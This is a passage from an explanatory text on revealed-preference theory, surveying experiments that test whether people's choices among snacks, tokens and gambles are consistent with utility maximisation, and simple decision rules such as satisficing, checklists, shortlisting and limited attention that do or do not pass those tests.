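Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer studied prices as well as what sellers said. In 2016 they reported that nearly all of 628 used-car dealers followed a version of the same rule: set a price by looking at similar cars, keep it for some weeks, and lower it if the car has not sold. This is close to what Simon expected of his house seller.

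A fully informed seller with a deadline would also accept less as the deadline approached, so a falling price does not rule out optimisation. The long periods without any change are harder to explain as optimisation, unless changing a price is costly. Measuring how much the dealers lost by following the rule would require knowing what each car would have sold for if listed at other prices, which their price lists do not record.

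## Evidence from laboratory budget experiments

Experimenters can control most of what purchase records leave uncertain. They set the prices and budgets, so no prices are missing and the budget lines can cross often. They can collect all the choices in about an hour, which gives tastes little time to change. They can also have participants consume the goods on the spot, so nobody stocks up.

In most budget experiments, participants make their choices knowing that the experimenter will draw one at random at the end and carry out only that one. Any choice might count, so they have a reason to take each seriously. They never receive two bundles, so an order on one sheet doesn't reduce how much they want on the next. The method relies on people judging each choice separately.

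### An hour of snacks and videos

Sippel (1997), in *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, studied how 42 students at the University of Bonn chose to spend an hour in his laboratory. They could only watch music videos, play a computer game, read magazines, or have cola, orange juice, coffee, sweets or snacks, all in amounts they had ordered beforehand. Each student filled in ten order sheets with different prices and budgets in an invented currency. A computer added up the cost, and most students took 30 to 40 minutes. Sippel then drew one sheet, and the student spent the next hour consuming what they had ordered on it. This design avoids two weaknesses of the hospital experiment that Varian analysed, in which patients shopped over seven weeks and some received food from relatives.

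The first version had 12 students. Two of its ten sheets offered the same affordable bundles, disguised by making all prices and the budget 15 per cent higher on one of them. Eleven students ordered different bundles on the two sheets, which GARP allows, but five of the 12 violated GARP in other ways. In the second version, 19 of the 30 students violated it, bringing the total to 24 of 42, or 57 per cent.

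Most of the mistakes were small. Only 11 of the 42 students had an Afriat index below 0.99, and only four had one below 0.95. In the second version, the median student violated GARP once out of a possible 45 times. But two students revealed a preference for each of their bundles over every other.

Sippel did not find these scores conclusive, because tolerating small mistakes makes the test easier to pass and he saw little reason to forgive noise in data that he had recorded exactly. He checked whether typing errors could explain the violations. He raised a student's order for one good by between 2 and 100 per cent, cut the order for another to keep spending the same, and ran the test again. Students with many violations still had them, and only those with one or two could become consistent this way. Since most students failed to optimise even in a simple setting, he thought the results might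 confirm that people are only boundedly rational.

His students were clearly trying to get what they wanted. Several switched between cola and orange juice depending on which was cheaper. Eleven students in the second version went back and changed an order. These changes never added a violation and usually removed some, which suggests that many violations were mistakes by the students' own standards rather than signs of unstable tastes.

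### Children, economists and animals

In *GARP for Kids* (2001), Harbaugh, Krause and Berry removed the arithmetic so that they could test children. Participants saw 11 lists, each with three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of fruit juice, and circled the combination they liked best on each. One list was then drawn at random, and they kept the combination they had circled on it.

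| Group | People | Pass GARP exactly | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged about 7 | 31 | 26% | 0.93 |
| Aged about 11 | 42 | 62% | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 55 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Simulated random choosers | – | 2% | 0.75 |

The simulated choosers picked at random from the choices that real participants had made on each list. Even the seven-year-olds did far better than the simulated choosers, and the eleven-year-olds were as consistent as the undergraduates. Among 37 eleven-year-olds with available school maths scores, higher scorers violated GARP less often, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because people who pass this test might fail a harder one.

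The experimenters first tried to use economics graduate students and professors as the adult comparison group. These participants knew the theory and mainly wanted to avoid an embarrassing violation. Most chose combinations containing only one good because they knew this would guarantee a pass, and the others violated revealed preference at least occasionally. The economists who passed this way may have gone home with snacks they didn't especially want, so a perfect score doesn't prove that someone chose what she liked best.

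Psychologists and economists have run simpler tests on animals. Rats and pigeons pressed levers for food, and the experimenters raised the price of one food by giving less of it per press. They also gave the animal enough extra presses to obtain its old diet. An optimiser should not then eat more of the food whose price rose. Harbaugh and colleagues report that 87 per cent of the rats and 81 per cent of the pigeons ate less of it. The test is weak, because an animal that divided its presses at random both times would pass about 61 per cent of the time if the relative price doubled. Each budget also lasted about two weeks, long enough for tastes to change.

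Language models can do better than people on simple budgets. *Revealed Rationality* reports that GPT-3.5 had an average Afriat index above 0.997 in a 2023 test with two goods.

### Fifty choices about risk

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, used money instead of snacks. Their 93 participants, students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, each made 50 choices. As in the later experiment with Chinese supermarket customers, they divided tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay. They chose each division by clicking on a point on a budget line. Each token in the account that paid was worth 50 cents.

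If one round allows at most 100 tokens in the first account or 50 in the second, putting everything in the first account pays either $50 or nothing. Holding about 33 tokens in each guarantees roughly $16.70. Money suits the test better than snacks or coffee because people can have enough of those but can always use more money.

Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who clicked at random on budgets like these, to find out how many choices the test needs.

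| Choices per person | Random choosers who pass exactly | Afriat index above 0.95 | Afriat index above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.2% | 37.3% | 50.6% |
| 25 | 4.3% | 14.3% | 28.9% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.05% |

With ten choices, more than a third of random choosers meet Varian's standard. Sippel used different budgets, so this figure does not apply exactly to his experiment, but it makes the small number of serious mistakes among his students less impressive. With 50 choices, the random choosers had an average score of 0.60 and none scored above 0.95. Most real participants scored much higher than the random choosers and only slightly below a perfect optimiser, although nine of the 93 scored below 0.80. These scores ignore differences of one token or less, because people cannot place a mouse pointer exactly.

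People were consistent in very different ways. One participant always held nearly equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts, and another nearly always spent equal amounts of money on them. A third split the tokens evenly when the prices were similar and put everything in the cheaper account when they were very different. Three more kept at least ten tokens in each account and put the rest in the cheaper one. Each of these patterns sounds like a rule that a person could state in a sentence. Most people's choices were less regular, and Choi and colleagues found no simple way to classify them all.

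### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a shorter version of the same task to members of the general public. They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands, and each made 25 choices online. People with more income or education made more consistent choices, as did younger people.

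The score also predicted wealth. When the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher, the household had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth, even compared with households of similar income, education, occupation and family structure. The estimate hardly changed when Choi and colleagues added variables that should be related to unobserved differences in people's constraints, tastes, information and beliefs. They chose wealth because it results from many decisions over many years, so a link with an online task would be hard to find unless both reflected something general. They concluded that the experiment measures a decision-making ability that matters in real life.

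The link is a correlation, however, and other explanations remain possible. People used to reading graphs or managing money may find the task easier, and wealthier people have more opportunity to practise managing money. Chen and colleagues compared Chinese shoppers' choices in the supermarket and in an experiment and found that the two sets of scores were unrelated, which is evidence against a skill that applies to all spending. Saving and investing may resemble the experiment more than grocery shopping does, though.

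### Whether a person's score is stable

If the score measures an ability, a person should get a similar score when she takes the test again. Nitsch, Lüpke and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, checked this with more than 1,600 participants in eight datasets, some of their own and some from earlier experiments. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. Under the convention they adopted, reliability is good above 0.75, moderate between 0.5 and 0.75, and poor below 0.5.

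In one experiment by Nitsch and colleagues, 148 people recruited online divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend 40 times, then repeated the task. The reliability of the Afriat index was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on how the screen presented the choices. When 97 of them returned five months later, it was 0.51, so the scores were about as stable over months as over minutes, but not very stable over either. Changing only the display, from a graph to a slider or a list, reduced the agreement between a person's scores to about 0.4. Nitsch and colleagues also split each person's choices in two existing datasets in half and compared the two scores. Reliability was 0.26 for the Berkeley data and 0.50 for the Dutch data.

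Guessing that everyone would get the average score was about twice as accurate as guessing that a person would repeat her earlier score. Nitsch and colleagues doubt that random mistakes explain this, because participants who got a chance to revise some of their choices became neither more consistent nor more predictable. A more likely reason is that most people score high, so there is little difference between them to measure.

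This means that most people's choices are close to what some utility function would produce, which supports optimisation as a description of behaviour. It also makes the index poorly suited to ranking people. The link with wealth can survive this noise, but a single score is very weak evidence about the person who got it.

### Choosing the better gamble

A participant can satisfy GARP perfectly and still choose a gamble when a clearly better one is within her budget. Suppose two accounts are equally likely to pay. A token costs 2 points in the first account and 1 point in the second, and she has 100 points. She always spends 70 per cent of her budget on the first account, whatever the prices, so she holds 35 tokens in the first and 30 in the second. For 95 points she could have held 30 in the first and 35 in the second. Both allocations give her an even chance of 35 tokens or 30, but the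 cheaper one leaves 5 points to buy more. Her choices never violate GARP, because spending fixed shares maximises a Cobb-Douglas utility function.

The gamble she passed up, with the extra tokens, first-order stochastically dominates the one she took: it offers at least as good a chance of winning any given sum or more, and for some sums a better chance. Hardly any theory of rational choice allows people to prefer a dominated gamble. When all the accounts are equally likely to pay, researchers can test for such preferences by allowing only utility functions that treat the accounts alike. A single choice can fail this test, while a GARP violation requires at least two.

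Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025), in *Ever Since Allais*, applied this test to 168 students at two Californian universities. Each made 50 choices, as in the Berkeley experiment, but divided the tokens among three equally likely accounts. The researchers calculated three versions of the Afriat index for each student, each allowing a smaller family of utility functions than the last.

| Utility functions allowed | Students who fit exactly | Students with an index above 0.95 |
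|---|---|---|
| Any in which more is better | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Only those that rank a dominating gamble higher | 0 | 28.0% |
| Only expected utility | 0 | 16.1% |

Under expected utility, the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953 that people violate one of the theory's assumptions, the independence axiom. The axiom is roughly that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble should not reverse her preference. Economists and psychologists responded with theories that relax independence, such as cumulative prospect theory, but most of them still rule out choosing a dominated gamble.

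The results suggest that this effort addressed the smaller problem. At the 0.95 standard, 72 per cent of the students failed even without the independence requirement, and adding it raised the figure by only 12 percentage points. For 85 per cent of the students, the shortfall from a perfect score to the dominance score was larger than the further drop to the expected-utility score. A theory that relaxes independence but keeps dominance can account for only the smaller part of their total shortfall.

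The third account matters partly because a loop without a contradictory pair, like that of the shopper who bought rice, beans and lentils, needs at least three goods. With only two, an economist cannot distinguish someone whose preferences run in a circle from someone who contradicts herself more directly. A few theories of risky choice allow circular preferences, but they cannot explain a contradictory pair. Dembo and colleagues found such a pair in the choices of every student who violated GARP. For all but four students, the index was the same whether the researchers checked only pairs or loops of every length. Allowing circular preferences therefore explains almost nothing more about the students' choices.

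The test also has more power with three accounts than with two. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but never violated the dominance requirement, and tested them for expected utility. Over 80 per cent of them had an index above 0.9 with two accounts, compared with only a little over 20 per cent with three.

Clicking on a three-dimensional budget on a flat screen is harder than clicking on a line, so some dominated choices may have been due to poor aim. But Dembo and colleagues found much the same pattern among 956 people who had chosen between two equally likely accounts. They also doubt that students were usually careful but occasionally guessed or used a low-effort rule, because scores from random halves of a student's choices closely matched her score from all 50. This argument does not apply to a student who used the same rule in every round, since she would also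 get similar scores on any half.

### Gambles with unknown odds

People often know less about their chances than these students did. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to *Ever Since Allais*, studies choices under unknown odds, using data on 154 participants from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. The design was the same as in *Ever Since Allais*, except that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds in a proportion that participants did not know.

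The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people avoid unknown odds in a way that fits no single estimate of the probabilities. Suppose a participant holds more tokens in the account with known odds than in the cheaper of the two accounts with unknown odds, although the known account costs more. This makes sense if she thinks the cheaper unknown account has less than a one-in-three chance of paying out. In another round the prices of the two unknown accounts swap, and she does the same thing, which makes sense only if she thinks the other one has less than a one-in-three chance. These beliefs contradict each other, because the two chances add up to two-thirds, but her choices may still satisfy GARP.

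Twenty of the 154 participants, or 13.0 per cent, satisfied GARP exactly, and the overall distribution of scores was very similar to the one for known odds, so not knowing the odds did not make people noticeably less consistent. Unknown odds did, however, leave more behaviour for rival theories to explain. Under expected utility with equal odds for all three accounts, 28.6 per cent of participants had an index above 0.9. The share rose to 44.8 per cent under any utility function that respects dominance at equal odds, and to 68.2 per cent when Dembo and colleagues allowed for participants acting as if the odds of the two unknown accounts shifted from one choice to the next.

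Dembo and colleagues also tested a model in which a person gives extra weight to the worse (or the better) of the two unknown accounts. It described 43 per cent of participants better than any utility function that respects dominance at equal odds, and did worse for 45 per cent. The payment method may also matter, because someone who dislikes unknown odds can treat the random draw at the end as a hedge. Dembo and colleagues think this had little effect, since participants saw the budgets one at a time and could not plan across them.

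### What each side can claim

Someone who agrees with Varian can find considerable support in these experiments. In the three-account experiment, 63 per cent of students scored above 0.95, a score that none of the 25,000 random choosers reached in the similar experiment with two accounts. High scores from supermarket records are much weaker evidence. The dominance results also make the financial losses look larger than they are. Someone who wastes 10 per cent of her budget in one round out of 50 can score no more than 0.90, even though she wastes only 0.2 per cent overall.

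Someone who agrees with Simon can reply that these experiments were designed to suit the theory, with clear prices, familiar goods or plain money, and no memory required. Even so, five students in six did not optimise exactly, and nearly three-quarters fell below Varian's own standard once the test also required them to avoid dominated gambles. Varian never expected exact optimisation, so only the second figure should trouble him. A person who turns down a better gamble at the same price is making a mistake whatever her tastes.

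Simple rules may also explain some of the high scores. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people may pass because they use a simple rule to cope with a complicated problem, and that the preferences an economist infers from their choices may then not be their true ones.

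## Simple decision rules and which of them pass the test

Some simple rules lead a person to buy exactly what a utility maximiser would buy at any prices. Others lead to choices that contradict each other, though with some of these rules this happens only when there are three or more options.

### Rules for dividing a budget

In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) had participants spend a budget on shares in imaginary companies. All the companies had the same chance of winning, and a participant's payment depended on how many shares she held in the winner. For example, she might have $450 to spend on shares in three companies, priced at $6, $12 and $14 a share.

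| Rule | Shares she buys | Utility function that gives the same choices | Attitude to risk it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy only the cheapest | 75, 0, 0 | Her total number of shares | Risk-neutral: only the average payment matters |
| Buy equal numbers of each | 14.1 of each | Her smallest holding | Infinitely risk-averse: only the worst outcome matters |
| Spend equal amounts on each | 25, 12.5, 10.7 | The three holdings multiplied together | Logarithmic: each doubling of the payment is worth the same |

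Spending equal amounts on each good is one case of spending fixed shares of the budget. Suppose a shopper always spends a quarter of her money on bread and three-quarters on coffee. At any prices, this split maximises the score ¼ log(loaves) + ¾ log(bags), which ranks bundles in the same order as a Cobb-Douglas utility function. With $40, she spends $10 on bread and $30 on coffee. Another dollar on bread would buy about a tenth more bread, whatever a loaf costs, and add about ¼ × 1/10 to the score. Another dollar on coffee would add about ¾ × 1/30, which is the same amount, so she can't raise the score by moving money either way.

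Each of these rules fits a utility function exactly, so the GARP test cannot detect it. The stricter dominance test can detect some people who spend fixed shares, such as someone who always spends 70 per cent on one of two equally likely accounts, but someone who spends equal amounts on each passes that test too.

Slightly more complicated rules can pass too. Three of the Berkeley participants kept at least ten tokens in each account and put the rest in the cheaper one. This rule fits a utility function in which each of the first ten tokens in an account is worth a hundred later ones. As long as neither account costs a hundred times as much as the other, someone maximising that function would fill both to ten tokens before buying more of the cheaper one.

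### A threshold rule that no utility function fits

A person may buy equal numbers of shares when prices are similar and only the cheapest share when prices are far apart. Halevy and Mayraz point out that an economist would infer infinite risk aversion from her choices at similar prices alone, and risk neutrality from her choices at very different prices alone. Neither inference would predict her choices well in the other setting.

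Suppose an investor buys equal numbers of shares in every company whose share price is at most twice the lowest. With two companies, her choices always maximise the sum of her larger holding and twice her smaller one. While she holds fewer of the more expensive shares, buying another adds two to her utility, and buying another cheaper share adds one. The more expensive share is therefore worth buying if it costs at most twice as much. Once her holdings are equal, another expensive share adds only one, so she buys no more of them than of the cheaper shares.

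With three companies the same rule can produce a contradiction. Halevy and Mayraz give this example, with a budget of 450 in both rounds:

| Share prices | Companies within the limit | Shares she buys | What the other round's bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12, 14 | The two cheapest | 25, 25, 0 | 436.36 |
| 8, 9, 16 | All three | 13.64 of each | 425 |

In each round she could have bought the other round's bundle and had money left over, so she violates GARP. In both rounds she holds equal numbers of the first two shares, so we can treat them as a single good, a pair. A share in the third company costs 78 per cent as much as a pair in one round and 94 per cent as much in the other, and she buys it only at the higher relative price. Under her rule she compares its price only with that of the cheapest share, so she doesn't notice that it has become more expensive relative to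 the pairs she gives up.

The contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to just under 436.36/450 of their size, so her Afriat index is about 0.97. She is nearly optimising by Varian's 5 per cent standard, although no utility function fits her choices.

The same rule can fail the test at other prices. Suppose the budget is 420, and prices are 10, 20 and 21 in one round and 14, 14 and 28 in another. She buys 14 shares in each of the first two companies in the first round, then 7.5 shares in all three in the second. The first bundle would have cost 392 in the second round, and the second would have cost 382.50 in the first. Her index is therefore 392/420, or about 0.93, which fails the 5 per cent standard. A high score applies only to the budgets she faced, and she may score lower on others even if she never changes her rule.

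### Rules for picking one option

*Satisficing.* Someone looking for a flat might take the first she sees that costs at most $900 a month and is within half an hour of her work. If she always looks at flats in the same order, her choices fit a utility function that ranks acceptable flats by their place in that order. If the order varies, she may choose flat A over flat B one week and B over A the next. An economist could still say she is indifferent between all acceptable flats.

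A satisficer who divides a budget can violate GARP even if she is indifferent among all the bundles she finds acceptable. The rice-and-beans shopper bought 6 kilos of food in January and 5.5 in February, for $10 each time. Perhaps she took the first combination she thought of that used up her $10 and came to at least five kilos. That would make her a consistent satisficer, yet her choices violate GARP with an Afriat index of 0.8. A utility function that gave the same number to every bundle of five kilos or more would fit her choices, but Afriat's theorem excludes such functions.

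A satisficer can also lower her standard over time, as the used-car dealers in Artinger and Gigerenzer's study did. Most of them cut a car's price by about 3 per cent if it had not sold after about 24 days.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed take-the-best in 1996 as a rule for judging which of two things is larger, richer or otherwise higher on some scale. A person goes through clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that differs between the two. Suppose she is judging which of two towns has more people, and her clues are whether a town has a university, an airport and a professional football team, in that order. One town has only a university, and the other has only an airport and a team. She picks the university town and ignores the other clues.

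Her judgements are always consistent with each other. If a town gets 4 points for a university, 2 for an airport and 1 for a team, she always picks the town with more points, because each clue outweighs all the later ones together. She doesn't add up points, but an economist could describe her as maximising a score.

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig's *The Priority Heuristic* (2006) extended this approach from judgements to choices between gambles. Under its rule for gambles without losses, a person first compares the minimum winnings. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the higher minimum. Otherwise she compares the chances of getting the minimum, and if they differ by at least ten percentage points, she takes the gamble with the lower chance. If they do not, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

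Offered a certain $3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, she takes the certain amount, since the minimums differ by $3,000 and a tenth of the largest prize is only $400. But this rule can lead her in a circle. Consider three gambles that pay nothing if she loses:

- a 29 per cent chance of $5.00
- a 37 per cent chance of $4.50
- a 45 per cent chance of $4.00

Consider a person who chooses between gambles by ignoring small differences in the chance of winning and taking the larger prize. She chooses $5.00 over $4.50, and $4.50 over $4.00, because the chances in each pair differ by only eight points. But she chooses $4.00 over $5.00, because its chance of winning is 16 points higher. No utility function fits this cycle, which arises because two small differences can add up to a large one.

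*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models* describes a largest-difference rule. A person finds the feature on which two options differ most and takes the option that is better on it, without working out how good either option is overall. Suppose she is choosing between a 40 per cent chance of $50 and a 50 per cent chance of $45, and measures differences in percentage terms. The second gamble's chance of winning is 25 per cent higher, while the first gamble's prize is only about 11 per cent higher, so she takes the second gamble.

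That gamble also pays more on average, $22.50 against $20. If one gamble's chance of winning is higby a larger factor than its prize is lower, its average payoff, which is the chance multiplied by the prize, is higher too. So for gambles with a single prize, she always makes the same choices as someone who calculates average payoffs.

### Checklists

Psychologists and marketing researchers often describe choice as going through a checklist. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012) showed in *A million answers to twenty questions* that choosing this way is almost the same as maximising utility. Their example is a customer at a used-car lot who first states the most she will pay, then asks for a manual gearbox, then a sports car, then an Italian one. At each step she drops the cars that lack the property, unless that would leave no cars.

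One utility function for her gives a car 27 points for being within her price limit, 9 for a manual gearbox, 3 for being a sports car and 1 for being Italian. A car within her price limit with none of the other properties scores 27, while a more expensive car with all of them scores 13. The checklist always leaves her with the highest-scoring cars on the lot. This method works for a checklist of any length, provided she always uses the same list in the same order.

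The reverse also holds when she chooses from a finite set of options, and the checklist can be short. Suppose she ranks four cars from best to worst. She can find the best one available by asking which cars are among her top two, and then which are her best or third-best. Each further question doubles the number of ranks she can tell apart, so twenty questions are enough for a million. Mandler and colleagues conclude that checklists are "a fast and frugal way to maximize utility".

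The theorem shows that everyone who uses a fixed checklist behaves like a utility maximiser. It also shows that a short checklist exists for every maximiser, but not that she could use it. To check whether a car is "best or third-best", for example, she would need to have ranked the cars already. Mandler and colleagues note that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use, because its properties may not group options in a natural way. On a budget line, where the options form a continuum, a checklist can come as close as one likes to the best bundle but may never finish.

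The equivalence can fail if a shopper uses a property that depends on the shop. Suppose she looks first at cameras on the top shelf, then at those costing between $225 and $250, and then at black ones. She may buy different cameras from two shops that stock the same models on different shelves, so her choices could contradict each other even though her procedure looks like a checklist.

### Shortlists

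Other procedures lead to choices that no utility function fits but that still follow a pattern. Economists test for such patterns using choices from menus, which are lists of separate options with no prices. When a person picks exactly one option from every possible menu, a utility function fits her choices if they satisfy Samuelson's weak axiom, applied to menus instead of budgets.

Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), weakened this condition to allow for shortlisting. A person who shortlists applies two criteria in a fixed order, the first to eliminate options and the second to choose from those that remain.

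Their example is a commuter with three routes to work. She first rejects any route she knows has more traffic than another, then takes the shortest one left. Route C is the shortest, followed by A and then B. She knows that B has less traffic than C, but she can't compare the traffic on A with that on either of the others.

| Routes open | How she decides | Route she takes |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No traffic comparison, A is shorter | A |
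| B and C | B has less traffic | B |
| A and C | No traffic comparison, C is shorter | C |
| A, B and C | B's lighter traffic eliminates C, then A is shorter than B | A |

Her choices between pairs of routes form a cycle, as they did with the priority heuristic, even though she is following a sensible procedure. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment in which 64 per cent of participants made at least one such cycle when choosing among only three options.

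Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices fit some shortlisting procedure exactly when they satisfy two conditions. Expansion requires that if she picks an option from each of two menus, she also picks it when the menus are combined. Weak WARP limits how additions to the menu can change her choice. For example, if she picks steak over fish when those are the only dishes, and again when a long list of pizzas is added, she must not pick fish when only some of those pizzas are added.

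These conditions still rule out some behaviour. Suppose the commuter takes B whenever only B and one other route are open, but takes A when all three are. Neither A nor C can eliminate B on traffic or on length, since she chose B over each of them. B should therefore survive both steps when all three are open, so no shortlist can explain her choice of A. Manzini and Mariotti note that adding more criteria would not explain it either.

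### Options that people overlook

A person may also fail to choose the best option because she never noticed it. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, model someone who has a fixed ranking but applies it only to the options she notices. Without any assumption about which options she notices, the model fits any choices, because she might have noticed only what she picked. Masatlioglu and colleagues therefore assume that removing an unnoticed option does not change which others she notices. This assumption holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, or only at the three cheapest suppliers.

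With this assumption, economists can learn about her ranking when an option disappears. If she picks one brand but switches when a different brand sells out, she must have noticed the brand that sold out. She therefore prefers her original choice to that brand.

Standard revealed preference can get a shopper's ranking backwards. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a shopper ranks muesli first, then bran flakes, oats and cornflakes. She visits only the first aisle of the supermarket, which holds two products. The shop always puts oats and cornflakes there when it has them. It can't put bran flakes beside cornflakes because the two boxes are too large to fit together, and it puts muesli there only if space is left over.

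When everything is in stock, she buys oats. When cornflakes sell out, bran flakes take their place and she buys those. When oats sell out too, she finds muesli and buys that. If the shop has only cornflakes and bran flakes, she buys cornflakes, because the bran flakes are in the second aisle. An economist who assumed that she had seen everything would conclude from this that she prefers cornflakes to bran flakes. But her purchase changed from oats to bran flakes when cornflakes sold out, so she prefers oats to cornflakes. It changed from bran flakes to muesli when oats sold out too, so she prefers bran flakes to oats. Together these imply that she prefers bran flakes to cornflakes, which is correct.

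Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices are consistent with limited attention if and only if the preferences inferred in this way never form a cycle. This condition is easy to satisfy. The table shows how often someone choosing at random from every possible menu would pass each test. The limited-attention figures come from *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025), and one can work out the others by counting.

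| Model | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking of all options | 25% | 0.1% |
| Shortlisting with two criteria | 50% | 1.3% |
| Fixed ranking, limited attention | 100% | 37.5% |

With three options, any choices are consistent with the limited attention model, so passing the test is no evidence for it. Even if the model is true, an economist may learn little from it, because she can infer preferences only when removing an unchosen option changes the choice. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) suggest adding a minimum level of attention, so that economists can infer more from choices about what is good for the person.

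People's choices may also not reveal which procedure they used, such as whether a shopper considered a product and rejected it or never looked at it. Carpentiere and Petralia study a stricter form of shortlisting, in which neither criterion contains cycles and the second ranks every option. They prove that it produces exactly the same choices as a form of limited attention in which people look only at the options that are easiest to examine.

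All these tests need far more complete data than shops provide. The theorems assume that the economist has seen a choice from every menu, and with ten options there are 1,013 menus of two or more.

### Why every rule can count as nearly optimal

Stahl (2015), in *Nearly-Optimal Dynamic Programming and Behavioral Rules*, goes further and argues that there can be no difference between following a rule and nearly optimising. He studies people who make a series of decisions, each of which may affect the next. He defines a nearly optimal person as one who usually takes the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, with mistakes that lose more value being less likely. In the simplest version, the chance that she takes an action with value u is e<sup>u</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>u</sup> over all her possible actions.

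A shopper might buy tea 80 per cent of the time and coffee 20 per cent of the time, for no reason. If we set the value of tea to the logarithm of 0.8 (about −0.22) and the value of coffee to the logarithm of 0.2 (about −1.61), the formula gives exactly these percentages. If her purchase affects later decisions, we subtract the value of what she can expect later from the value of each drink and call the remainder her immediate reward. Stahl shows that this works for every rule, so every rule is a nearly optimal solution to some problem.

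The only restriction left is that she must choose each action with the same probability whenever she is in the same situation. Even this rules out nothing if the date counts as part of the situation.

This result does not apply to Varian's test, because the test uses one ranking of bundles for every purchase and the economist cannot choose new rewards for each situation. That is why the threshold rule fails GARP, even though it is also nearly optimal in Stahl's sense. Stahl would reply that tastes do depend on the situation, such as how hungry someone is or what she last ate. But if the economist lets tastes vary freely with the situation, any set of purchases passes the test.

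Stahl concludes that economists can and should stop interpreting behaviour as optimisation. His theorem alone does not support this, because if the two descriptions fit exactly the same behaviour, it gives no reason to prefer either. He also argues that people could not carry out the calculations, and that models of rules will predict new choices better. He accepts that economists would lose utility as a measure of welfare, and suggests asking instead how much tax a person would pay before she became as likely to vote against a policy as for it.

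Theories of simple rules can be just as untestable if people can switch freely between rules. *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk* (Seror, 2026) uses ten rules for choosing between two gambles, such as comparing only their worst prizes or only their most likely ones. Two of the rules are to consider only the left gamble and to consider only the right one. Someone who switches between these two could make any sequence of choices.

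Seror therefore asks how far repeated use of the same few rules can explain a person's choices. He compares the result with what he gets after shuffling that person's left and right choices among the problems. In data on 686 people, the most concentrated explanation used the equivalent of about 1.8 rules per person. For 64 per cent of them, it was more concentrated than random switching would produce, at the 1 per cent significance level.

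## Experiments that observe how people choose

Many simple rules lead to the same purchases as maximising some utility function, so an economist who sees only the purchases often can't tell how a person chose them. Some experimenters have therefore observed what people do before their final choice, or asked them afterwards whether they stand by it.

Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, point out that satisficing fits any final choices if the order of search can vary, so final choices alone cannot test it. They propose recording which option a person would take at each moment of her search. If she switches from one option to another, she has seen both and prefers the second. A satisficer's switches must never form a cycle, and she must keep looking until she finds something acceptable or runs out of options.

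### Recording provisional choices

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, put this into practice with students at New York University. Each option was an amount of money written as a sum in words, such as "seven plus two minus five minus one", which is worth $3. A list had 10, 20 or 40 options, with three or seven operations in each sum. Most amounts were small, averaging about $4, but a few were much larger. Because more money is better for everyone, the experimenters knew which option each student should want.

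In the ordinary version, 22 students searched for as long as they liked and only the final choice counted. They missed the best option in 38 per cent of rounds and lost an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of the largest amount on the list. This loss is well over Varian's 5 per cent limit, although it leaves out the value of the effort they saved.

In the main version, 76 other students could select any option at any time and change their selection as often as they wanted. The computer paid each student for the option she had selected at a random moment within two minutes. She learned the moment only afterwards, so she had a reason to keep her selection on the best option she had found so far. In a survey, 58 of the 76 said they had always done this.

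Someone who works out one sum at a time should switch only to larger amounts. Almost 70 per cent of the students followed this pattern in more than nine in ten of their switches. Of the 76 students, 68 fitted it better than 95 per cent of simulated students who switched at random. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the amount at which these 68 were willing to stop. They assumed that each student had one such amount for each type of list, and that it varied randomly by about a dollar between decisions.

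| List | Missed the best option | Average loss | Estimated stopping level | Decisions to stop or continue that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short sums | 11% | $0.42 | $9.54 | 90% |
| 20 short sums | 26% | $1.62 | $11.18 | 87% |
| 40 short sums | 38% | $2.26 | $15.54 | 82% |
| 10 long sums | 47% | $3.69 | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 long sums | 59% | $4.51 | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 long sums | 81% | $8.30 | $10.84 | 78% |

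Someone who stopped at random would fit the estimated stopping levels half the time. This is a low benchmark, since Caplin and colleagues estimated the levels from the same decisions. A better reason to believe in the levels is that the obvious alternatives do worse. Students who found a large amount early stopped quickly, whereas they would have kept looking if they had been searching for a fixed time. The students who switched most often took longest.

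Students may also have looked at every option but got the sums wrong. For 40 short sums, the typical error would have to be about $3.50, nearly as much as the average option was worth. Even with errors that large, simulated students lost only $0.75 a round, a third of what the real students lost. The simulated students also switched to smaller amounts more often than the real ones.

Fifty-three per cent of the students worked mainly from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In a further experiment, 21 students chose from lists that mixed sums of different lengths, and they tended to look at the shorter ones first. An economist who saw only their final choices might have mistaken these habits for preferences.

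### Whether they stopped at the right point

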